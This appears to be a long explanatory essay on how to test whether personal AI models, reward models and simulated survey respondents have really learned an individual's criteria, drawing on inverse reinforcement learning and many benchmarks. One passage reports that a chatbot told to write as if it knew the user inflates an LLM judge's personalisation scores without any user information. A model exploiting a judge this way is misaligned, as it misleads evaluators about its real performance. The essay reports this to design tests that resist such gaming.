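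A formula can also outperform a clinician without using the clinician's weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights outperformed real judges, provided that someone had first chosen the correct sign for each cue. In an example from his 1979 article, three facts about applicants to a graduate programme, weighted equally, correlated at 0.48 with the ratings that professors later gave them. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated at only 0.19. When almost any sensible weights predict well, accurate predictions are poor evidence that a formula has recovered a particular judge's weights. A personal model could likewise predict an editor's verdicts from sensible but generic weights, having learned only opinions that the editor shares with others.

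### What no amount of behaviour can settle

Computer scientists later proved stronger limits. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. It represents the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the behaviour as a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that even when a policy is fully known and known to be optimal, a large set of reward functions would make it so. The simplest, given in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is zero everywhere. If nothing matters to the editor, all possible sets of verdicts are equally good, including the real one. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the most. This is a reasonable rule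 of thumb, but it adds no evidence about which reward function is true.

People also make mistakes, which makes it harder to infer their reasons from their verdicts. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns goals into actions and includes the person's biases and lapses, so the person's policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

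The usual answer to a surplus of explanations is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The editor values nothing and produces these verdicts regardless.
- The editor values producing exactly these verdicts, and does so perfectly.
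- The editor values avoiding exactly these verdicts, and fails every time.

Each of these needs little more than a list of the verdicts. A sensible account, in which the editor wants good essays but overrates famous authors and gets impatient before lunch, has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is longer but do not prove it, and all their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

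They also show, with a simpler argument, that reversing the sign of the reward function R leaves the policy unchanged if the planner p also pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives: −p(−R) = p(R). An editor who wants good sourcing and chooses competently makes the same choices as one who wants bad sourcing and always chooses the opposite of what they want. The second description is only two minus signs longer, so we can hardly use simplicity to choose between them.

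More data would not help here, because the argument already applies even to an observer who can predict every choice. Following a classification by Amin and Singh, Armstrong and Mindermann separate ambiguities that more observation can remove from those it cannot. The doubt about length is of the first kind, since seeing the editor judge short, well-sourced pieces removes it. But if the editor rejects more pieces before lunch, more verdicts won't reveal whether the impatience is a lapse or a policy. A model meant only to predict the next verdict should include the time of day, while one meant to stand in for the editor probably shouldn't. Someone has to make that decision on grounds other than the verdicts.

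### Assumptions and designed cases

One reply is that people constantly attribute goals to each other and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. For example, almost everyone would assume that an editor has not spent a career trying to publish the worst essays available, and that assumption is enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

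Personal models contain such assumptions too. The formula behind most reward models, σ(r(A) − r(B)), assumes that people usually choose what they value more and that their errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's errors are systematic. If an editor repeatedly overrates famous authors, a model trained with this formula will treat that error as a preference for famous authors. Another assumption is that verdicts follow a weighted sum of a few shared features. It rules out so many explanations that 10 or 30 verdicts can be enough to choose among the rest, but if it is wrong, the model will still find the best-fitting weighted sum.

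The publisher can also choose the cases instead of waiting for submissions, putting together 100 in which length and sourcing are unrelated, with 25 of each combination. Fifty of these would be discordant, as many as in about 1,000 ordinary submissions. Similarly, in regression, when two features correlate at 0.90, estimating their separate weights equally precisely takes about five times as many cases as when they are uncorrelated, since 1/(1 − 0.90²) ≈ 5.3.

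A program can also choose the questions as it goes, as PReF does. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses a similar principle to have a language model ask questions. In one test, the model had to find out people's tastes in films. Another language model played 200 different people, using written profiles that the first model was not given.

Designed cases have weaknesses too. A two-page essay with forty references may strike the editor as odd, and the verdict may reflect that oddness. Designed cases also separate only the features that their author thought to vary. Even so, they address the length problem directly rather than assuming it is solved.

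### Planting the criteria

Nobody knows a real editor's criteria for certain, so researchers can't directly check whether a model has learned them. Some researchers instead simulate people whose rule for choosing is known, as Barreto and colleagues did with their simulated users. They can then compare that rule with what a model learned from the choices.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses a task of this kind from Qiu and colleagues. An imaginary traveller chooses between flights according to hidden weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and a language model has to recommend flights. The paper compares the model with an ideal assistant that assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round. This comparison shows why a model fails. If the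 ideal assistant is also unsure what the traveller wants, the choices contained too little information. If it is sure and the model is wrong, the model failed to use information that was there.

Average scores can mislead even when the criteria are known. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) compared a language model's recommendations on new decision problems with the choices that were best for the decision maker. The model reliably learned some kinds of preferences and persistently failed to learn others. A model with a respectable average score therefore gives bad advice to users whose preferences it fails to learn.

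*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never included the weights in the training data. The models could not use common sense to guess the weights because they were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

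After training, each model made 50 new choices on behalf of every character, and the researchers estimated its weights from those choices. The correlation with the planted weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model, so both had learned most of the criteria from verdicts alone, with 50 verdicts per character. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

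In a separate conversation that showed none of the choices, the researchers also asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for a character. The reported weights correlated with the weights the model actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models' reports were more than guesses about what people usually like.

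This method builds on *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. Plunkett and colleagues report that Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of, for instance, risk-seeking behaviour, and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking without any hint in the prompt. A broad tendency is easier to report than five numbers, but in both studies the models described something they had learned only from examples of behaviour.

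A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a model can choose largely by the right criteria and still describe them poorly. If the publisher asks a fine-tuned model why it would reject submission 101, the answer is a hypothesis to check against the model's other predictions.

The models' reports became more accurate after Plunkett and colleagues trained them on the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters whose tastes the models had not been trained on, they rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. In these cases the models chose by their own ideas of what, for example, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models inspect anything inside themselves. Training on the choices may have made accurate reports more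 likely as a side effect.

### A benchmark that flattery can't pass

Random weights also solve a problem with measuring style. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) studies whether a chatbot can adapt the style of its answers to a user who never states a preference. Researchers often use another language model to judge this, but Spohn and colleagues show that such a judge easily goes wrong. They told Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it information about any user. When asked simply how personalised the answers were, the judge gave an average score of 8.89 out of 10, up from 1.90 without the instruction, although its rating of their quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. When the judge had a profile of the user to check the answers against, the score rose less, from 4.87 to 5.48, but Qwen had never been given that profile. The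 judge also rated Qwen's ordinary answers as more personal than those of a much smaller model, although neither model had any information about the user.

Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, is built so that such tricks earn nothing. Each simulated user has attributes that show in how they write, such as being enthusiastic, anxious or verbose. Each also has preferences about the answers they get, such as liking them persuasive, casual or gentle. A table of random numbers, C, connects the two. If the list **a** describes the user's attributes, their preferences are **p** = C**a**. In one run enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers, and in the next they may dislike persuasion or care only about gentleness. A judge scores an answer y separately on each quality j, giving Jⱼ(y), and the answer's reward is

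r = Σⱼ pⱼ · Jⱼ(y)

The benchmark comes with a proof that a chatbot which ignores the user's history has an expected reward of exactly zero. Suppose the chatbot's standard answer is very persuasive, and the judge gives it 9 out of 10 for that. An enthusiastic user's weight on persuasion is zero in most of the random tables, and in the rest it is +1 or −1 equally often. Persuasiveness therefore earns the answer +9 as often as −9, and averages zero. The general argument is the same. Substituting C**a** for **p** turns the reward into a sum of terms Cⱼᵢ · aᵢ · Jⱼ(y). The random numbers in C are independent of the user's attributes and of an answer that ignores the user's history, so the expected value of each term is

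E[Cⱼᵢ] · E[aᵢ · Jⱼ(y)]

The first factor is zero by design, so the judge's bias, which affects only the second factor, contributes nothing, however large it is. Stereotypes about what enthusiastic people enjoy contribute nothing for the same reason.

The main experiment used ten attributes and ten qualities. Each user had one active attribute, and each attribute affected the preference for one quality. A language model rewrote ordinary chatbot prompts in each user's manner. The methods could learn from 4,000 training users, with each user's score available for any answer. They were then tested on 1,000 new users, with two prompts from each. The results table gives the ratio of users who got a better answer than the unpersonalised one to users who got a worse one, averaged over ten random tables. A value of 1 means no benefit.

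| Method | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen 3.5 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Show the model good and bad answers for three similar users | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Show it summaries of what three similar users like | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Turn the user's prompts into a learned addition to the input | 1.00 | not tested |
| Routing: classify the user, then give a style instruction | 1.40 | 1.79 |
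| Routing with the user's true preference supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The unpersonalised models score close to 1, as the proof requires. Routing was clearly the best method. A small classifier reads the user's prompts and predicts the one quality that matters most to them, and the chatbot then gets an instruction such as "be persuasive" or "avoid being persuasive". With Qwen, about 64 per cent of the users who noticed a difference were better off. Supplying the true preference raised this to only 74 per cent, partly because short factual questions allow little variation in style and partly because the standard answer sometimes already suits the user.

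More evidence helped. Routing's score rose from 1.79 with two prompts per user to 2.21 with four, and fell to 1.52 with one. Cutting the training users from 4,000 to 500 lowered it to 1.23. The task was much easier with only two attributes and two qualities, where routing scored 4.61. The score was slightly lower, at 1.68, for users with two active attributes. Adapting the style through routing with Qwen also lowered accuracy on a test of age bias from 0.93 to 0.79.

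All of this concerns style, which is the criterion here because the users were defined by the style they want. The magazine's publisher has verdicts to learn from, but the benchmark's new users never gave any. The classifier learned from other users' scores which way of writing goes with which preference, then matched each new user to a type, of which there are only 20 when one attribute is active. Success on APM therefore shows that a method can learn an arbitrary link from evidence and apply it to a new person, but not that it can learn one person's criteria from that person's own decisions.

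### From planted rules to real people

Planted rules are most informative when a method fails. If a model can't recover five weights from clean, consistent choices, there is little reason to trust it to recover an editor's reasons. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on real people. Macbeth never makes mistakes, changes his mind or cares about anything outside his five attributes, all of which the experimenters supplied as numbers. Plunkett and colleagues planted weighted sums and then looked for weighted sums, so their results could not have revealed a character whose reasons applied only under certain conditions. A language model invented the writing styles of the users in APM, and their prompts may contain stronger cues to their attributes than real people's prompts do.

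With random rules, a model also can't use knowledge that would help it in ordinary life. Most editors dislike wrong dates, and a model that starts from this assumption will need fewer verdicts. An experiment with random weights measures how well a model learns from evidence alone, which matters most for an editor with unusual tastes. The result could underestimate how well a model would learn the judgments of people with common tastes.

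The publisher could make the planted rule more realistic by using the magazine's own files. They would invent a rule, such as "accept if well sourced", apply it to old submissions, and pick 100, of which 95 are either long and well sourced or short and poorly sourced. They would then fit a model to these invented verdicts and test it on other old submissions where length and sourcing are unrelated. A score near 50 per cent would mean that this method, on these texts, learns length instead of sourcing. A score near 100 would mean that it can learn sourcing when the verdicts depend on it. Neither result would show what the real editor wants. Nobody can randomly assign the editor a new taste, so tests on real people have to compare the editor with someone else, for instance by checking whether the model predicts a colleague's verdicts just as well.

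## Which tests show that something personal was learned?

People agree about many things, so a model can predict someone's verdicts accurately without having learned anything about that person. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each rate three articles from 0 to 100. For each article, a model predicts that all three will give the item mean, which is the average human answer to one question or case.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Prediction for everyone |
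|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Article 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Article 3 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The model is 10 points off on each of Ana's and Cleo's ratings and exactly right on Ben's. Its average error is 60/9, or 6.7 points. Studies often define accuracy as 100 minus the average error on a 100-point scale, which gives this model 93.3 per cent, although it can't tell Ana from Cleo. (The mean here includes each person's own rating. If the model averaged only the other two people's ratings, it would still score 90 per cent.)

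Subtracting the item mean from each person's answer exposes the problem, because it leaves only that person's deviation from the mean. Ana's deviations are +10, −10 and +10, Cleo's are −10, +10 and −10, and Ben's are all zero. The model always predicts a deviation of zero, so it explains none of these differences. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) score models of survey respondents by subtracting the human item mean from every answer and every prediction, then squaring the correlation between the two sets of deviations.

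A correlation across articles can also mislead. This model predicts the same rating for everyone on a given article, yet across the three articles its predictions correlate at 0.93 with Ana's ratings, 0.93 with Cleo's and 1 with Ben's, because all three people like Article 1 best and Article 3 least. A correlation across people avoids this problem. It takes one article at a time and measures whether the model predicts higher ratings for the people who gave higher ratings. For this model it can't be calculated, because the predictions don't vary from person to person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, correlate across people to avoid this problem.

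Psychologists encountered this problem earlier when studying how well people judge each other's personalities. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* gives the example of Paige, who may describe Tyler accurately only because Tyler resembles the average person. The study calls this normative accuracy, as opposed to distinctive accuracy, which concerns how Tyler differs from the average person. Researchers using the Social Accuracy Model, as in the online dating study *Who Did I Swipe On?*, isolate distinctive accuracy by subtracting the sample's mean on each item.

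Subtracting the item mean removes shared opinion but leaves a person's general harshness or generosity. If the magazine's editor rejects more submissions than colleagues do, a model that has learned only to write "Not for us, I'm afraid" will still get some credit. Ahn and colleagues therefore also separate each person's average deviation, which a model can predict without reading the question, from the person's remaining deviations on particular questions.

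### Models that know less

Another way to detect shared opinion is to run the same model with no personal data. Peng and colleagues tested predictions of people's answers in 19 new studies. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent on the usual measure of accuracy. A language model given no information about the person scored 73.4 per cent, and one given the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions scored 74.8. The personal data added only 1.4 percentage points, although a score of 74.8 per cent on its own might suggest that the model closely matched the person.

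They also tried giving the model only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party. It scored 74.6 per cent, which was not significantly different from the result with the full record. This comparison detects opinions that a person shares with similar people. If the baseline had no personal data, those opinions would count as personal. The check is useful for any model that works from a short profile. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) give their personalised reward model a card describing the user, for example as a well-educated, working-age adult in a major city who tends to be critical. Many people fit that card, so success with it would show that the model has learned what a type of user wants.

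For the magazine, the equivalent would be a model told only that it is predicting the editor of a popular science magazine. If it does as well as the model with the hundred decisions, those decisions have added nothing. If it does worse, the decisions have added something, but what they added could still be a surface cue or a stock phrase.

### The swap test

The swap test scores a model built for one person against another person's verdicts. Suppose the editor and a colleague judge the same new submissions. Where they agree, the editor's model is right about both or wrong about both. Where they disagree, it is right about exactly one of them. If they disagree on a share d of the submissions, and the model sides with the editor on a share q of those, then

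accuracy for the editor − accuracy for the colleague = d · (2q − 1)

With disagreement on 20 per cent of submissions and q at 75 per cent, the gap is 10 points. If the two editors had disagreed on only 4 per cent, the gap for the same model would have been 2 points. This makes q more informative than the gap, but estimating it takes enough disagreements. If a model had no tendency to side with either editor, a split of 21 to 9 or wider among 30 disagreements would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If the editors disagree on 20 per cent of submissions, finding 30 disagreements would take about 150 submissions.

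A model of shared opinion will usually side with the editor if the editor's taste is more conventional than the colleague's, so its q is not always 50 per cent. The publisher can check for this by measuring q for a model without personal data, or by also building a model of the colleague and swapping in both directions.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) prompts a model with examples of one evaluator's judgments to predict that evaluator's verdicts. Because several evaluators had judged most of the items, the researchers could run a swap test on the existing predictions. They scored the predictions made for other evaluators against the target evaluator's verdicts, and these did worse than the predictions made for the target. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned a model's survey predictions to other participants 10,000 times. The share of variation in deviations that the predictions explained fell from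 4.44 per cent to at most 0.036 per cent, so the little the model had captured was specific to the person.

Often no two people have judged the same cases. Researchers then test the model against the same person's verdicts but give it someone else's history, which usually changes the topics too. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much the change in topics matters. They tested a model that assigned news articles to one of 15 categories, given six earlier articles from the same user's record as its history. The test covered 1,605 articles from 323 users.

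| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles to match the user's in category and content | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, with a model trained to use history | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

A user's own history improved performance by only 2.3 points over a model that had learned to work without one. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 points, but this overstates personal learning because the other 7.9 points, allowing for rounding, reflect the harm from an irrelevant history. Hiding the history from a model that had learned to rely on it lowered performance by 4.8 points, which also overstates the benefit.

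Much of the effect came from topic. When Romanova and colleagues reduced each history to its six category labels, the gap between using the user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points, or 86 per cent of the original. For users whose data had not been in the training set, the user's own history outperformed a similar user's by 0.65 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Choosing a category for an article involves less taste than accepting or rejecting it, so there may have been little personal to learn. But topic could also produce an equally large gap if an editor's decisions were swapped for a random editor's.

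A fairer swap uses the record of someone with a similar history. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces individual records with other users' records on similar content, but cautions that even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of whose history is used. The swap test detects shared opinion, and a well-matched swap also removes the effect of topic. A model can still pass by learning another surface cue in the editor's record, or how often the editor says no.

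### The retest ceiling

The retest ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people do not always repeat their own answers. For example, no model can fully predict an editor who would accept an essay on Monday and reject it on Thursday. Researchers estimate the ceiling by asking the same people the same questions twice. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues used, people typically answered again after about four weeks, and 61.2 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable. That is the most any model could explain, because the rest was noise.

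A model can agree with a person's verdicts more often than the person does on a second round. Suppose an editor accepts or rejects submissions by a fixed rule but makes a mistake on one in ten, independently each time. Two rounds of verdicts on the same submissions will then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them, while a model that has learned the rule perfectly will match either round 90 per cent of the time.

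Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's retest accuracy, but this ratio can hide how much of the score comes from opinions people share. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed one such evaluation, in which people reproduced their earlier answers with 81.6 per cent accuracy and the model predicted them with 72.7 per cent, a ratio of 89.0 per cent. Predicting each item's mean answer for everyone scored higher, at 92.6 per cent.

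A better summary starts from what a predictor can score without distinguishing between people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues, gives the figures for an American social survey. Giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3 per cent of participants' answers, the best prompted model matched 72.8 per cent, and participants matched 79.5 per cent of their own answers two weeks later. The model therefore covered 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, or about two-thirds. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92 per cent, but that ignores the 59.3 per cent baseline. Retesting participants shows how much a better model could still gain, but it can't distinguish between the four things a model might have learned.

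### Both orders, and one change at a time

When a model compares two texts in one prompt, it may favour whichever comes first, regardless of content. Shuffling the order stops position from favouring the right answers overall, but doesn't show how often position decided the result. A model with 75 per cent accuracy might judge three-quarters of the pairs correctly in either order. Or it might judge half of them correctly in either order and choose by position on the rest, getting half of those right by luck. Showing every pair in both orders distinguishes these cases. Reward models that score each text separately don't have this problem.

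The most direct way to separate surface cues from criteria is to use pairs that differ in only one feature, as in the trial with joined sentences. The same comparison of editor and model works for any feature and has four possible results.

| | The model's predictions change | The model's predictions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The editor's verdicts change** | It has learned the criterion, if both change in the same direction | It has missed a criterion |
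| **The editor's verdicts stay the same** | It relies on a surface cue | It is right to ignore the feature |

A model that always predicts the stock phrase will give the same answer to both versions, so these pairs detect it too. They do not detect shared opinion, because correcting a wrong date might change almost any editor's judgment. Some pairs should therefore vary a feature that matters to this editor and not to the colleague. Others should test when a criterion applies, for instance by adding contrary evidence to an essay and to a profile of a scientist.

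### Two benchmarks for personalisation

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build pairs of answers that differ only in whether they meet a particular user's wants. They took 2,830 questions from an existing collection, each from a different user and accompanied by that user's earlier posts and a list of points the answer should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one covering those points and one avoiding them. A reward model passes if it ranks the answer that covers the points higher.

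Most of the reward models received no information about the user, so they should have scored about 50 per cent if the pairs differed only in personal matters. Many scored around 70, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, scored between 72 and 76 depending on the subject area. When Gemini had the user's list of points, it scored 98 to 99 per cent. About half of its gain over guessing therefore required no personal information.

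Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal and general standards, since many users want things almost everyone wants, such as clear structure and practical advice. In their example, the user's list included communication with a supervisor. The preferred answer encouraged a conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one focused narrowly on technical matters. A model could choose correctly there by using general ideas about professional behaviour.

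The explanation is plausible, but the other checks mainly test whether style alone reveals which answer was preferred. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as the frequency of words like "the" and "of", could tell preferred from rejected answers 61 to 65 per cent of the time. Rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so the models weren't relying much on exact wording. But rewording keeps the content, and an answer that leaves out what the user asked for may be worse by anyone's standards.

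Judging by the annotators' ratings, reward models may be choosing answers for their general quality. In every subject area, annotators gave the rejected answers lower average scores for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On helpfulness, the averages were 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5 for rejected answers and 4.89 to 4.97 for preferred ones. Ma and colleagues regard both sets as high in quality, but a small, consistent difference can be enough for a reward model to pick the better of two answers. One useful test would be to replace the user's list of points with one from another user who asked a similar question. If reward models still favoured the same answers, general quality would be the likelier reason. Ma and colleagues report no such test, and they shuffled the order of the answers instead of showing both orders.

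Adding a description of the user raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, mostly by a few points, for reward models fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. It lowered accuracy in 10 of 15 for models fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter version.

*PersonaFeedback* has a different weakness. It found that retrieving a user's history helped little compared with having no information about the user. Its 8,298 test cases concern 200 invented people. Nine evaluators read each person's profile and chose the answer that suited that person better, and the majority choice became the correct one. A model given the written profile did consistently better than one given retrieved history, but the evaluators had used the same profile to choose the correct answers. The history consisted of posts and reviews that a language model thought the invented person would find interesting, and it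 contained no verdicts. In one case, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat after skiing, and the search returned only notes about a fat-loss diet. The result is a reason to be cautious about retrieving scattered fragments, but an editor's past decisions might be more useful than these histories were.

A model could also get many of the easier pairs right without knowing anything about the person, by choosing the more verbose answer. A separate reward model rated the correct answer as the more verbose one in 82 to 84 per cent of the easy pairs and 61 to 67 per cent of the hard pairs.

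### The smallest sufficient set

The publisher could justify the claim that a model has learned the editor's criteria by testing it on two sets of new cases. The first would be at least 150 ordinary submissions, judged by both the editor and a colleague with similar experience. Where the editor and colleague disagree, the model should match the editor's verdict clearly more often than a model trained the same way on other editors' verdicts does. This combines the swap test with the comparison without personal data, and success would show that the model has learned something personal.

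The second set would contain pairs that differ in only one feature. The model's predictions should change when the editor's verdicts change and stay the same when they don't, and at least one feature should matter to the editor but not to the colleague. Success would justify saying that the model learned the editor's criteria, but only for the features tested.

The other tests are only sometimes needed. A demographics-only model adds little if the colleague is a close match for the editor. Showing the texts in both orders matters only when the model reads two at once. If the model falls short, the publisher needs to retest the editor, because the editor's inconsistency may explain the errors.

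## Do simulated survey respondents answer like the people they copy?

A simulated respondent is a personal model that answers survey questions as one real person would. Many papers call it a digital twin. Surveys make these models easy to test because thousands of people answer the same questions, which lets researchers measure shared opinion, and the same people can be asked again a few weeks later. Multiple-choice answers also prevent a model from using a person's stock phrases. But a model can still answer correctly just because the person holds a common opinion.

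### Two hours with an AI interviewer

Park and colleagues built simulated respondents from interviews. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. It followed a script written by researchers outside the team, first asking participants to tell their life story and then asking about topics such as race and arrests. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

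In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answers the survey as each person. The prompt never includes the person's own answer to the question being asked.

| What the prediction uses | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
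| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

Giving the model a person's demographics was hardly better than giving it no information about them, while giving it an interview added nine points. Models given more information also moved away from the language model's default answers, the ones it gives with no information about the person. The model given demographics matched the default on 75 per cent of answers and the actual person on only 61 per cent. The model given interviews and surveys matched the default on 64 per cent and the person on 73 per cent.

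In one test, Park and colleagues had a language model turn each interview into bullet points that kept the facts and dropped the person's phrasing. Accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent, so the predictions depended mainly on what people said and very little on their phrasing.

The researchers estimate that what people said in their interviews directly answers about one in ten survey questions and gives a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A model can make this inference without knowing anything about how the student judges things.

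In the economic games, where people had to make decisions, the richer data from interviews and surveys did not improve predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Two fine-tuned models had lower errors, 0.24 and 0.25, but they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

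### The 85 per cent figure

The best-known figure on simulated respondents comes from the 2024 version of the same study. Park and colleagues reported that their models reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The figure is the ratio of those two accuracies, not the share of answers the models got right.

On the 2026 figures, the same ratio is 87 per cent for interviews alone (69.4 divided by 79.5), 92 per cent for interviews and surveys together, 76 per cent for demographics, and 75 per cent for giving everyone the most common answer. If giving everyone the most common answer would also have scored about 75 on the 2024 data, a score of 85 was only about 40 per cent of the way from ignoring the person to matching the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes another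 version of the study, in which interviews reached 83 per cent and demographics alone 74.

Peng and colleagues also pointed out that the correlations in the 2024 results were calculated across questions, not across people, so shared opinion could inflate them. They further objected that outsiders could not tell how much the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. Park and colleagues have since screened all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. The interviews remain private, and three of the researchers have founded a company, Simile, that develops simulations of this kind.

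### Five hundred questions per person

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total, and made the data public. The first three waves included 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, along with classic experiments on judgment and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. The fourth wave repeated the experiments and the purchase decisions. The researchers withheld each person's answers to these repeated questions and gave a language model the rest of the record.

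GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 71.7 per cent for accuracy. Random answers scored 59.2 per cent, and people answering a second time scored 81.7 per cent against their own earlier answers. The model's score was therefore 88 per cent of the people's, close to Park and colleagues' 85 per cent. As the last section explained, predicting the average answer for everyone produces an even higher ratio on these data.

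Some of the errors suggest that the language model's own knowledge and opinions overrode the record. About 45 per cent of the participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a small risk of death but prevented a larger one, while only 4 per cent of the simulated respondents did. 98.8 per cent of the simulated respondents gave the exact number when asked to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 45 per cent of the participants supported more deportations, but 74 per cent of the simulated respondents opposed them.

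Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone would be to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Using new studies reduced the risk that the results were already in the language model's training data, which was a problem with most earlier tests because they used famous experiments.

In these studies, as the last section reported, the full record added only 1.4 points of accuracy and did no better than 14 demographic facts. It did more for the correlation across people, which averaged 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with nothing personal. The last figure is above zero because people sometimes saw different versions of a question, which drew different answers. A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

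The record can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model predicts 3 for both from demographics, but might predict 3 and 5 from the full record. It would then rank the two people correctly but still be one point off for each.

Even with a full record of hundreds of a person's answers, the model responded more like a typical member of that person's demographic group than like the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers differed on average by 0.25 from the person's own, by 0.13 from those it gave based on demographics alone, and by 0.18 from those it gave with no information about the person.

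### Four parts of an answer

Toubia and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Peng and colleagues about the same simulated respondents. Ahn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the predictions were scored. Toubia and colleagues relied on accuracy, which shared opinion can inflate, while Peng and colleagues also used correlations across people. Among 52 papers that used language models in place of human respondents, Ahn and colleagues found only six that compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. None of the six checked whether each question's average answer would have predicted those answers as well.

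They ran that check on four datasets: Twin-2K-500, Peng and colleagues' new studies, a collection of 210 social science experiments, and a survey from the 2016 American election. Predicting the average of other people's answers was 1.1 to 2.9 points more accurate than the language model on all four.

To find out what the models were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + the person's usual deviation + the person's stable deviation on this question + noise

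Suppose the average answer to a question is 50 out of 100. Ana tends to answer 5 points above average on every question. On this question she consistently goes another 20 points higher, but this time she happens to answer 3 points lower than usual. Her answer is 50 + 5 + 20 − 3 = 72.

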